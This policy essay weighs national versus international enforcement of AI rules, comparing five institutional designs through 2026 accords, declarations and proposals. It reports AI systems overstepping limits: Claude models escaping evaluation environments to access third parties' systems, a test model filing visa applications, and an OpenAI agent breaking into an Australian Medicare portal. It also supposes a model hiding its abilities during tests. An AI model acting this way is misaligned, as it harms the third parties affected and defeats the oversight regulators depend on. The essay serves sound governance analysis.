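# Who Should Enforce International AI Rules: National Regulators or an International Body

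## International rules, national regulators and the state of AI enforcement

International AI rules are commitments that governments make to one another about how companies may build, test, sell and use artificial intelligence. A rule might require developers to check before release whether a model helps people make biological weapons, or to tell foreign governments when a model breaks into someone's computers. Once governments agree on a rule, each country's regulator can enforce it on the companies in its territory, or an international organisation can enforce it on all of them. There are also mixed designs, such as a 2023 proposal for an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries instead of companies.

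The choice of enforcer matters most for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of these models, and people nearly everywhere use them. A developer's home regulator is the national authority with legal power over it. Importing states are the countries where people buy or use the developer's product, or feel its effects. There are far more importing states than home states, and they mostly depend on a foreign regulator's willingness to act against a company from its own country.

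A national regulator has investigators, courts and a body of law that companies' lawyers already know. It can also inspect a company's trade secrets without the company fearing that a rival state will read them. A central body, meaning an international organisation that sets standards, checks compliance or imposes consequences, is less influenced by any one country's industry, but it has only the powers and staff that governments give it.

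### Four tasks

People use "enforcement" for anything from writing a safety standard to fining a company. Dividing enforcement into four tasks is useful because different bodies can do them.

Someone has to set a standard precise enough that two people with the same facts would usually agree on whether a company met it. "Models must be safe" is too vague, while a rule that developers must run specified tests on any model above a certain size before anyone outside the company uses it comes closer. AI standards also need frequent rewriting, because a test that was hard for last year's models may be trivial for this year's.

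Monitoring means collecting information about what companies do, through audits, routine reports, incident reports and whistleblowers. A monitor needs access and technical skill but not the power to punish companies, so private auditors can do the job.

Then somebody must decide whether a company broke the rules, which takes judgement. Suppose a model escapes from a test environment and gets into another company's network. The developer may have ignored an obvious weakness, or it may have taken every precaution the standard required and been unlucky. Whoever decides has to hear the developer's side and give reasons that will hold up on appeal.

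The last task is to penalise violators by fining them, ordering them to withdraw a model, revoking their licence or prosecuting them. Each penalty requires the enforcer to be able to reach the violator's people or property. This is the hardest task to move to a central body, because governments have police, courts and access to bank accounts, and international organisations generally have none of these.

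Enforcement in the strict sense means investigating a suspected breach of a rule and imposing consequences for it. That covers the last two tasks and the part of monitoring that begins once somebody is under suspicion. A regime can do well on the earlier tasks and still fail at enforcement, because good standards and honest auditors may produce extensive evidence about a company that nobody acts on.

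### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty is an agreement between states and generally binds only them. If a treaty contains a testing requirement, an AI company normally has no duty that a court would enforce until national law creates one.

An international AI rule usually goes through several stages before it is enforced. Governments sign the treaty and then ratify it, which means formally accepting it as binding. A legislature writes the requirement into a statute and assigns an authority to apply it. The authority needs a budget, engineers who understand the models, and a legal right to demand documents. It then has to open a case and reach a decision that holds up in court. A government can stop at any of these points. Non-enforcement occurs when a government has accepted a rule but does not apply it, or applies it only on paper.

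In Britain, a treaty does not change domestic rights until Parliament legislates, whereas Dutch courts can apply some treaty provisions directly. This difference matters less than it seems for AI, because a treaty that requires governments to "ensure" that developers run tests still leaves inspections and fines to national law.

A state does not automatically break a treaty when one of its companies breaks a testing rule, because international law does not treat everything a private firm does as an act of the state. The state is responsible for its own omissions, such as failing to pass a law, failing to set up a regulator, or ignoring violations. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it cannot use gaps in its domestic law as an excuse. A foreign government therefore ends up complaining to the company's home government, usually through diplomats, when neither may have investigated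 the company.

Importing states can fine a foreign developer's local subsidiary or keep its product off the market, but they have much less power over what happens inside the developer's own labs, where some problems start. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed third parties' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from evaluation environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Restricting sales does little about accidents in testing, so someone needs authority over the lab itself.

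### Who can enforce what in late 2026

The European Union can fine companies that break its AI rules up to 3% of their global turnover, according to Euronews in *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). No worldwide body can fine a frontier developer or order it to stop training a model. In the United States, where the companies with the best-known models are based, the main federal instrument is voluntary.

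On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Under the accord, each company should have internal controls that track what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

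Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it to reporters as morally binding. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Existing law still applies to the signatories, so an injured party can sue, but nobody can take a company to court simply for breaking the accord.

The US government has since put slightly more pressure on AI developers. In October its AI task force told companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers. Days later the task force adopted its charter, which set a 120-day deadline for working out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on topics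 including "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The American position could therefore change by mid-February 2027.

In December the task force and the six companies added deadlines to the accord, which originally had none. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last item is softer, since the companies "will aim to have" a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, in the White House's wording, which Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

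These dates let an outsider ask on 1 January whether a given company has hired an auditor, but they do little more. As Stan notes, no date binds the auditors to finish their work. The company also chooses its own auditor, and any bad findings go to its own board. The Atlantic Council argued in *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. Reputation can sometimes secure good behaviour without either, but the argument seems right to me for the case enforcement exists to handle, when a company decides that its promise has become too expensive to keep.

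To put that more plainly: reputation may keep a willing company to its word, and penalties are there for the unwilling one.

### The international texts

Eight days before the accord, a group of governments asked for something stronger in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the website of the President of Finland. The president of the European Commission signed it, as did leaders and ministers from about twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

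The signatories want mandatory testing before deployment, with outside evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that would set standards, enable verification (checks by other parties that states and companies do what they agreed to do) and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. The Call is not binding and provides for no enforcer. The proposed institution would have no stated power to rule against companies or punish them.

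Nine states and nine companies backed the Paris Declaration of 9 November (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The states include France, Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada, and the companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and share information about serious incidents. Developers also committed to having ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use.

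The signatories chose national regulators for oversight. Companies are to comply with standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities," and those authorities are to oversee their compliance. The signatories did not specify which authorities these are or what happens to a company that falls short. The obvious candidate for Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft is an American authority, but the American government did not sign.

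The declaration has no ratification procedure and no penalties, so it looks like a political commitment rather than a treaty. Three days later, two of its signatories, Britain and Norway, agreed on a separate text, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which states explicitly that it "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law".

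Britain has a larger project for 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20, the forum of major economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants nations to support the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The planned "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). It is still a plan, so it binds nobody, and Burnham's government has not named an enforcer. The G20 is a sensible forum because all six of the major powers missing from the September Call belong to it. Krasodomski thinks Britain can lead there but needs the support of the United States and China (*How the UK should push for safer AI*, 2026).

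After presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and according to the Chinese account, AI would stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). These remarks are not binding and provide for no enforcement. Bessent's remark also concerns military use of AI rather than the regulation of developers.

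Set against the four tasks, the texts look like this:

| Text | Sets standards | Monitors | Decides on a breach | Penalises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US accord | The companies | Internal teams and hired auditors | Board committees review compliance | Nobody |
| Call for Control | Governments, perhaps a new institution | Independent evaluators, perhaps the same institution | Nobody named | Nobody named |
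| Paris Declaration | National authorities, with a common evaluation framework | National authorities and outside evaluators | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Manchester Compact (plan) | Undecided | Independent checkers, not yet named | Undecided | Undecided |
| US-China statements | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

### The central problem

Governments could have international AI rules enforced by home regulators, meaning those in the countries where AI companies are based, because they have the legal power and can get the evidence. But strict enforcement could hurt the home government's own interests, since a successful AI company brings it tax revenue, investment, and perhaps a military advantage over a rival. Much of the harm from a badly controlled model, meanwhile, may fall on other countries.

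For example, suppose that delaying a risky model would cost the developer's country $10 billion and prevent $40 billion of expected harm worldwide, $8 billion of it at home. The delay would leave the world $30 billion better off but the home country $2 billion worse off, so even an honest, careful government would allow the release if it counted only its own citizens' interests.

American policy in autumn 2026 fits this picture fairly well. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The October order to report rogue behaviour is the partial exception, but it followed an incident that affected the US government itself. An Anthropic model in testing had submitted visa applications, Gold reports, citing a State Department spokesman.

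The Australian government, by contrast, learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The two incidents show the position of a country that imports AI. Its citizens can suffer the harm, while another government has the power to investigate the lab and many of the reasons not to. Two incidents are too few to establish a pattern.

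## Five ways to divide enforcement

Governments could split the four tasks in dozens of ways, but most proposals for AI resemble one of five designs. The table lists them from most national to most international.

| Design | Sets standards | Monitors | Decides on a breach | Penalises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate national rules | Each country | Each country, as far as it can reach | Each country | Each country, including importing states acting against foreign firms |
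| 2. Common standards with self-reporting | Countries together | Home regulators, whose governments report on their own work | Home regulators | Home regulators |
| 3. Common standards with certification of countries | A central body and national regulators | Home regulators watch firms; the central body watches countries | Home regulators for firms; the central body for countries | Home regulators penalise firms; other members restrict trade with uncertified countries |
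| 4. International monitoring with national penalties | A central body | The central body | Home regulators, using the central body's evidence | Home regulators |
| 5. International inspection with collective sanctions | A central body | The central body | The central body or its members | Member states together |

The last column changes least. Even under design 5, member states carry out the sanctions. The designs differ more in who can inspect a company and whose account other governments must rely on when something goes wrong.

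### Separate national rules

In design 1, every country writes its own AI law and applies it to anyone who does business there. No government needs another's consent, so countries that import AI can start at once. The EU's AI Act applies to American and Chinese developers in this way. Australia similarly plans to legislate standards for all frontier AI companies that want to operate there, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has announced (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026).

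The weak point is collecting the penalty. In February 2022 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Clearview AI €20 million. Clearview, an American company, had gathered billions of photographs of faces from the internet so that police forces could search them, and the Garante found that it had no legal basis for doing this to people in Italy. Clearview answered that European privacy law did not apply to it because it had no office or customers in the EU. Italy has not collected the money. It would probably need an American court to reach Clearview's bank accounts, and American courts traditionally refuse to collect another government's fines. When the Dutch authority also fined Clearview in 2024, it complained that earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct and said it would look into holding the directors personally liable.

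The Garante had much more success against OpenAI. In March 2023 it ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy, added privacy notices and an age check, and restored the service within about a month. The regulator and the privacy law were the same in both cases, but OpenAI wanted Italian customers and Clearview had no Italian customers to lose. When an importing state acts alone, its power over a foreign developer depends largely on how much business the developer does there, so the EU has plenty of power and a small country has much less.

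### Common standards with self-reporting

Developers have their own reasons to prefer common standards. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that a multinational AI company does not want to give a dozen governments slightly different information in a dozen ways. (The initials in the title stand for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons.)

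In design 2, governments agree on one set of rules, each home regulator applies them to its own companies, and each government reports its progress to the others. The Paris Declaration is a loose version of this, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights is a more formal one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The convention's members must report periodically to a conference of the parties on how they have implemented it.

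Such reports are cheap to produce, and they are fairly good at exposing a government that never passed the law, since statutes are public. They are much worse at showing whether a regulator uses the law it has. Suppose a government reports twelve investigations of AI developers and no fines. The companies may all have been innocent, or the regulator may have closed every file after a call from the ministry of industry. Only the people who wrote the report can tell which happened, because other governments have no way to learn it from the report.

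### Certification of countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries whose laws and regulator meet a standard. It would not send international inspectors into companies. The paper calls this jurisdictional certification and takes the idea from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering, where international bodies already examine governments in this way. The proposal covers only civilian AI. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft.

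The first step is to write the standards. Countries with advanced AI industries would set up regulators and help other countries build similar ones. The regulators would then work out minimum standards with the IAIO, some for AI firms and data centres and others for the regulators themselves.

Each country would next write the standards into its own law. Trager and colleagues leave governments some freedom over how, but they sketch a system with three licences:

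- A developer would need a licence for any model above a certain amount of training computation. Before training it would tell the regulator what data, methods and hardware it planned to use. The developer or a third party would evaluate the risks, and the regulator could check that the training really ran on the declared hardware. After release, the regulator would also control access to the model and require protection against copying.
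- An AI firm that trains large models would need a licence as a firm, which would depend on its security and its record of following the rules.
- A data centre operator above a certain size would need a licence too. It would have to refuse service to unlicensed firms and projects, account for the chips it bought, and report customers who were training frontier models.

The data centre licence probably matters most. A developer that ignored the other two would have trouble finding anywhere to train its model, and the regulator would hear about each big training run from two parties instead of one. Trager and colleagues also want new liability laws, so that victims of a badly made model can sue even if the regulator missed the problem.

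The IAIO would then certify the country if it had put the standards into law and its regulator could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues expect the IAIO to check results as well as laws. It would never license or fine a company. Its certificate would matter because other members could restrict trade in AI products and chips with countries that lacked one.

A country that can't afford a regulator staffed with machine-learning engineers could opt to have the IAIO monitor its firms. IAIO staff would do the technical checking, and the country's own authorities would impose any penalty. For full compliance, the country would have to show that the findings led to action. Some governments might choose this even if they could manage alone, because outsiders would trust the result more. Hans Blix, who used to run the IAEA, once compared its work to a lift inspection, because people have less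 faith in a certificate signed by the building's owner.

Trager and colleagues chose to certify countries largely because international inspectors could learn, and leak, the secrets of leading labs. They are less settled on who would run the organisation, which might be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a public-private partnership. They suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. That would help bring in the United States and China, but it would also give both a say in whether their own regulators are good enough, which seems like a serious weakness in a scheme meant to catch governments that go easy on their companies.

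### How the 2023 thresholds have aged

Trager and colleagues suggested licences for AI models that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train and for data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips. They offered both figures as examples and expected the training figure to need adjusting.

The example threshold for computation was low even then. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released five months earlier, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train by Belfield's figure, twenty times the threshold. The EU later set its threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models at 10²⁵, and in September 2024 Belfield described 10²⁶ as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. Belfield also thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations was possible by 2030. If training runs grew steadily from GPT-4 to that size, the largest in 2026 would use around 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the IAIO's example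 threshold.

The chip figure was reasonable given the computation figure. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training, so a thousand of them perform 4 × 10¹⁷. A data centre just under the chip limit could therefore reach 10²⁴ operations, the point at which a model needed a licence, in about 29 days. But xAI had 100,000 such chips in one cluster by late 2024, and at the same efficiency that cluster could reach 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours.

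Multiplying both numbers by a thousand would still leave a problem, because training methods also improve, so a given amount of computation produces a better model every year. If methods become three times as efficient annually, a run of 10²⁴ operations in 2026 would match a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ using 2023 methods, slightly more than GPT-4 used. If a regulator raises the threshold in step with the largest training runs, it stops examining models that would have led the world three years earlier, but if it leaves the threshold alone, it has to license far more models than it can examine properly.

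I don't see any number solving this for long, so it should be easy to change. Scholefield and colleagues report that Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two specialists in computing thresholds, would revise them as often as every couple of months. Treaty amendments take longer than that, so under any design with common standards, governments would do better to let a technical body set the number.

### International monitoring with national penalties

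Making the IAIO's optional monitoring of firms compulsory would produce design 4, in which an international staff gathers evidence about a company and the company's home government decides how to respond.

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which AI safety institutes (government bodies that test models) would evaluate each model above a computation threshold during its development. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computation their customers used. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to ensure that development paused. The states would keep "ultimate responsibility" for enforcement. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might carry out the inspections, to reduce suspicion between governments.

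That last suggestion matters because the safety institutes are national. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country. Other countries would then need to accept its results without repeating the tests, an arrangement known as mutual recognition. An American institute, for example, would test American models and report the results to everyone else. Without the international inspectors, this treaty would move back towards self-reporting, although better-qualified people would write the reports.

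With real international monitoring, a home government could no longer use the common excuse that it had seen no evidence of a problem, because other governments would have read the same findings. It could still say that the evidence did not amount to a breach, or impose a fine too small to matter to the company.

### International inspection with collective sanctions

In design 5, a government that protects its companies faces consequences from the other members. The usual model is the IAEA, which can refer violations to the UN Security Council.

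Belfield proposes an International AI Agency along these lines. Like the IAEA, it would promote frontier AI and share its benefits as well as set safeguards and check compliance. At first its staff would mainly compare what companies had published with what they had promised. Later they would try remote checks on computing hardware that do not reveal what the hardware is working on, and eventually auditors would visit data centres. The sanction would be what Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified that country's regulation of frontier AI.

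The IAIO would examine countries, while Belfield's agency would look at individual firms and computing clusters. This difference is smaller than it appears, because Belfield treats the two as points on a spectrum and the chip rule depends on certifying a country's regime. A firmer difference is that Belfield's proposal would let outsiders carry out inspections themselves.

Several of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed go further and would forbid some AI development altogether. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would begin regulation at 10²¹ operations, a thousandth of the IAIO's figure. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would let only a joint international laboratory build models above 10²³ operations, and would ban any model above 2.5 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 is just below that limit, so today's frontier models, which use more computation, would be illegal. PauseAI, a campaign group,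 would start regulating at 10²⁵ and set up an international AI safety agency. A joint laboratory would remove part of the enforcement problem, because governments would run the largest projects themselves, but they would still have to find any secret ones.

One of the three criticisms of the nuclear comparison that Belfield answers is that governments agreed about nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. Belfield replies that the main powers already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing will provide evidence of how serious the threat is. The first claim has held up reasonably well, judging by what leaders have said in the past few months. The second depends heavily on the tests, and Scholefield and colleagues quote the British safety institute's own warning that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as "safe".

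Critics also object that software, unlike uranium, is not physical. Belfield replies that training a frontier model needs a huge, expensive and visible installation, perhaps using five gigawatts of power by 2030, and that five to ten companies can afford one. This answers the objection well for training but poorly for what happens afterwards, since anyone with a copy of a finished model can run it on far less hardware, and counting chips reveals little about what an agent is doing with them. Belfield also says the proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved so much that scale mattered less.

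Belfield says most assessments judge the IAEA remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards and monitoring compliance, although it has also been accused of failing. The difficult case is North Korea, which tested a bomb in 2006 even though the agency had found it was breaking its obligations and referred it to the Security Council. The inspectors did their job, but the states responsible for acting on their findings could not agree on anything strong enough to work.

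Trager and colleagues raise two objections that I find harder to answer. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors verify the declarations of countries without nuclear weapons. Copying that bargain for AI would leave the leading AI powers uninspected, though theirs are the labs everybody else wants inspected. Referral to the Security Council is also slow and highly political, and the United States and China could each veto action over their own companies. Belfield's chip rule avoids the veto but runs into a similar problem, because a threat to cut off chips will worry the United States, where Nvidia has its headquarters, less than most other countries.

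### The case against treaties

Some researchers think governments should not pursue a treaty, at least for now. Scholefield and colleagues summarise their reasons as rivalry between the great powers, different regulatory approaches in the United States, China and the EU, and the time it takes to negotiate and ratify a text. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, and separately Huw Roberts and colleagues, would instead strengthen existing institutions, including UN bodies, the G7, technical standards organisations and the network of safety institutes. These can produce codes of conduct and technical standards without ratification. They point to climate policy, where treaties operate alongside scientific panels, smaller clubs of countries and business coalitions.

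Some positions fall in between. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas worry that a separate treaty for each AI problem would fragment the law. They prefer a framework convention, in which states first agree on broad duties and fill in the details through later protocols, as they did on climate change. Trager and colleagues note that the IAIO might not need a treaty, since the organisation that manages internet domain names works without one.

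The non-binding texts of autumn 2026 mostly match what the sceptics forecast. They also give nobody the job of penalising a company, which a treaty could do. Scholefield and colleagues still want a treaty, but they accept that the public and politicians may first have to see the risk differently. They suggest that people may respond only to actual harm, so governments should set up incident reporting first. Australia has since provided an example.

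### The Medicare breach under each design

OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards usual in public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. Then, early on 19 June 2026 Australian time, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

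OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it the next day. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email was sent. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had meant to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

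ABC News reports that it is unclear whether the Medicare breach broke any Australian law. A government review made 18 recommendations, all of which the government accepted. One was that ministers "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). The government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it rapidly or for refusing independent checks of their models (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The review also suggested making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by an AI model it had developed.

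In this thought experiment, the breach happens exactly as it did, but one of the five designs is already in force. For designs 2 to 5, the United States is a member with a working AI regulator, and the common standards cover agents inside the lab and require developers to report serious incidents immediately. None of this was in place in June.

| Design | Who hears from OpenAI | Who investigates OpenAI | Who could penalise |
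|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate national rules, as in June | Australia, when OpenAI decides to write | OpenAI itself | Australian prosecutors, if the breach was a crime |
| 1. Separate national rules, with Australia's planned regulator | The Australian regulator | The Australian regulator, as far as OpenAI cooperates | The Australian regulator |
| 2. Self-reporting | The American regulator, which should pass it on | The American regulator | The American regulator |
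| 3. Certification of countries | The American regulator, which should pass it on | The American regulator, whose work the IAIO later reviews | The American regulator; other members could act against the United States if it kept failing |
| 4. International monitoring | The central body and the American regulator | The central body | The American regulator |
| 5. International inspection | The central body, which tells its members | The central body's inspectors | Member states together |

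A duty to report would have warned Australia at most four weeks sooner, the time between OpenAI's internal record and its email. OpenAI apparently did not know about the incident during the eight weeks before that, so it could not have reported it then. International monitors might have noticed sooner, but if OpenAI's own staff had to review billions of runs to find the incident, a small outside team would probably have missed it too. Requiring developers to monitor their agents as they run would help more, and governments could adopt that rule under any of the five designs. Australia itself caused the last nine days of delay, though an international arrangement would presumably give companies a better point of contact than a tip-off inbox.

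The designs differ most in who investigates. Services Australia could examine its own servers, but the evidence of why the agent lacked the usual safeguards, and whether anyone at OpenAI had seen warning signs, was in California. Under self-reporting or certification of countries, Australia would have to trust an American regulator to look for that evidence and share what it found. Under international monitoring or inspection, people who answered to neither government would look for it.

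Penalties, however, favor national enforcement in this case. Albanese called the direct implications of the breach minor, and nobody would cut off a country's chips or cancel its certificate over one statistics portal. A fine is about the right size, and in every design only a national authority can impose one. For an incident like this, Australia may do best with its own reporting law and regulator, since OpenAI wants to do business there. These would be little use against a developer with no Australian customers, which could leave an Australian fine unpaid, as Clearview has done with Italy's. Australia could also do little about a long run of such breaches that the American regulator kept ignoring. The IAIO's certificate, or a collective sanction, might be worth setting up for that situation.

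## The trust each design requires

Suppose the American regulator in the Medicare example wrote to tell the Australian government that it had investigated OpenAI and found no breach. An official in Canberra would want to know whether the regulator's engineers were good enough to find a breach, whether the regulator would have acted against an American company if they had found one, and whether the letter was true. These are separate questions, because a regulator with excellent engineers may take orders from a minister who wants the company left alone, and an honest, determined regulator may have no staff who understand the model.

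If international inspectors had investigated instead, the official could worry less about the American regulator but would have to ask whether the inspectors were impartial. The American government would ask that too, and whether the inspectors could keep OpenAI's secrets.

If national regulators enforce the rules, countries that import AI systems must trust the regulator in the developer's home country. If an international body enforces them, the home countries must trust that body to keep secrets, because their companies hold most of them. An arrangement that reassures Australia may therefore be unacceptable to the United States.

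### What governments must believe under each design

Under separate national rules, governments need little trust in one another. Italy fined Clearview without having to decide whether any American regulator was trustworthy. But a country acting alone still has to rely on someone else's account of what happened inside a foreign lab, and if the lab's home country has no working regulator, it has to rely on the company's.

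Self-reporting requires the most trust in other governments. Every member has to believe, without any check, that each important home regulator is competent, willing to act and truthful.

Certifying countries would reduce some of this need for trust. The IAIO's examiners could test a regulator's competence fairly directly by looking at its staff, budget and legal powers, and perhaps by having its engineers evaluate a sample model. Willingness to enforce is harder to test, because a regulator's leniency shows mainly in the cases it drops or never opens. Members would also have to trust the IAIO to refuse a certificate to the United States or China if either failed to qualify.

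With international monitoring, the home regulator's competence and honesty matter much less, but its willingness to act matters just as much. International inspection with collective sanctions depends very little on the home regulator, but members must rely on one another to carry out the sanctions, and that reliance worked badly in the case of North Korea.

| Design | Home regulator is competent | Home regulator will act against its own firms | Home regulator's reports are true | Central body keeps secrets | Central body is impartial |
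|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate national rules | Only for events inside foreign labs | Only for events inside foreign labs | Only for events inside foreign labs | No central body | No central body |
| 2. Self-reporting | Essential | Essential | Essential | No central body | No central body |
| 3. Certification of countries | Needed between reviews | Needed, and hard to review | Needed between reviews | Needed a little | Essential |
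| 4. International monitoring | Needed a little; the central body must be competent instead | Essential | Needed a little | Essential | Essential |
| 5. International inspection | Hardly needed; the central body must be competent instead | Hardly needed; members must be willing to impose sanctions | Hardly needed | Essential | Essential |

Moving enforcement to a central body therefore replaces trust in other governments with trust in that body, and whether this is an improvement depends on the body. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation that handles sensitive evidence needs a system for protecting it and a reputation for technical, unbiased judgement. It can earn that reputation by checking claims against several sources, rejecting unsound claims and taking care over the nationality of its staff. A new AI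 body would not yet have done any of this, so for its first few years members would be trusting its rules and its board rather than its record. They might reasonably prefer a national regulator that they had watched at work for decades.

Even in aviation, where the central body is old and respected, the United States does not rely on it alone. Trager and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether other countries meet the international standards, and can bar the airlines of those that don't. They suggest that countries with frontier AI could do the same. But if a leading country also insisted on monitoring foreign firms itself as a condition of trade, an IAIO certificate would be less valuable.

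### The secrecy argument

The leaks that Trager and colleagues fear could come from ordinary inspections, because an inspector who can judge a frontier model may learn how to build one. Some checks carry little risk. An evaluator can test whether a finished model gives instructions for a terrorist attack without knowing how the developer trained it. Other checks are likely to need much closer access to the developer's methods, so inspectors could learn its algorithms, data preparation methods and most important training settings.

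An inspector could reveal a developer's secrets without being dishonest or stealing a file. A technique that makes training ten times as efficient might fit on one page, and an inspector who understood it would still understand it after changing jobs. A rival developer that learned the technique could use 10,000 chips to train a model that used to need 100,000. The central body would also have to store some of what its inspectors found, and foreign intelligence services would try to copy it. Trager and colleagues mention a belief that some countries have already used the IAEA to discover technological secrets.

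Leaks from inspections could harm others as well as the developer, and might increase the risk that inspections are meant to reduce. A training method that reached a rival government could help its armed forces, and one that spread widely could help people with no interest in safety rules build dangerous models.

In the IAIO proposal, the national regulator is a "firewall" against leaks because it inspects the labs and the IAIO examines only the regulator.

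Changes to the standards could still reveal some information. Suppose an American lab finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation. The licensing threshold is now too high, but if the American regulator asks the IAIO to lower it tenfold, every member can guess that somebody has made a breakthrough. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators could estimate efficiency from a model's test scores and the computation it used, without learning the method. They also suggest that a government could recommend a standard without explaining why, as intelligence services sometimes give a conclusion without its source, although other governments may then be less likely to follow the recommendation. Trager and colleagues still expect some countries to withhold information that would have served the public.

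The secrecy argument is persuasive for inspections of training, especially when some inspectors come from rival countries, but it is a weak reason to keep foreigners from testing finished models. A national regulator does not prevent all leaks either, since its engineers can change jobs and its computers can be hacked.

### What the barrier hides

Rules that protect a lab's secrets can also hide a regulator's failures. Suppose the American regulator closes a case against a developer whose model had hidden its abilities during tests. To judge that decision, an IAIO examiner would need the test results, the training records and the developer's explanation, but the regulator could withhold most of these as sensitive. It might be right to do so, but the examiner could not tell from its answer whether it was protecting a trade secret or the company. *Verification for International AI Governance*,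 by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this trade-off between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

A refusal to share evidence does not prove guilt. In 1998 Brazil accused Canada of breaking trade rules by subsidising its aircraft industry. Carnegie and Carson write that the Canadian government held back much of the information that could have helped to clear it.

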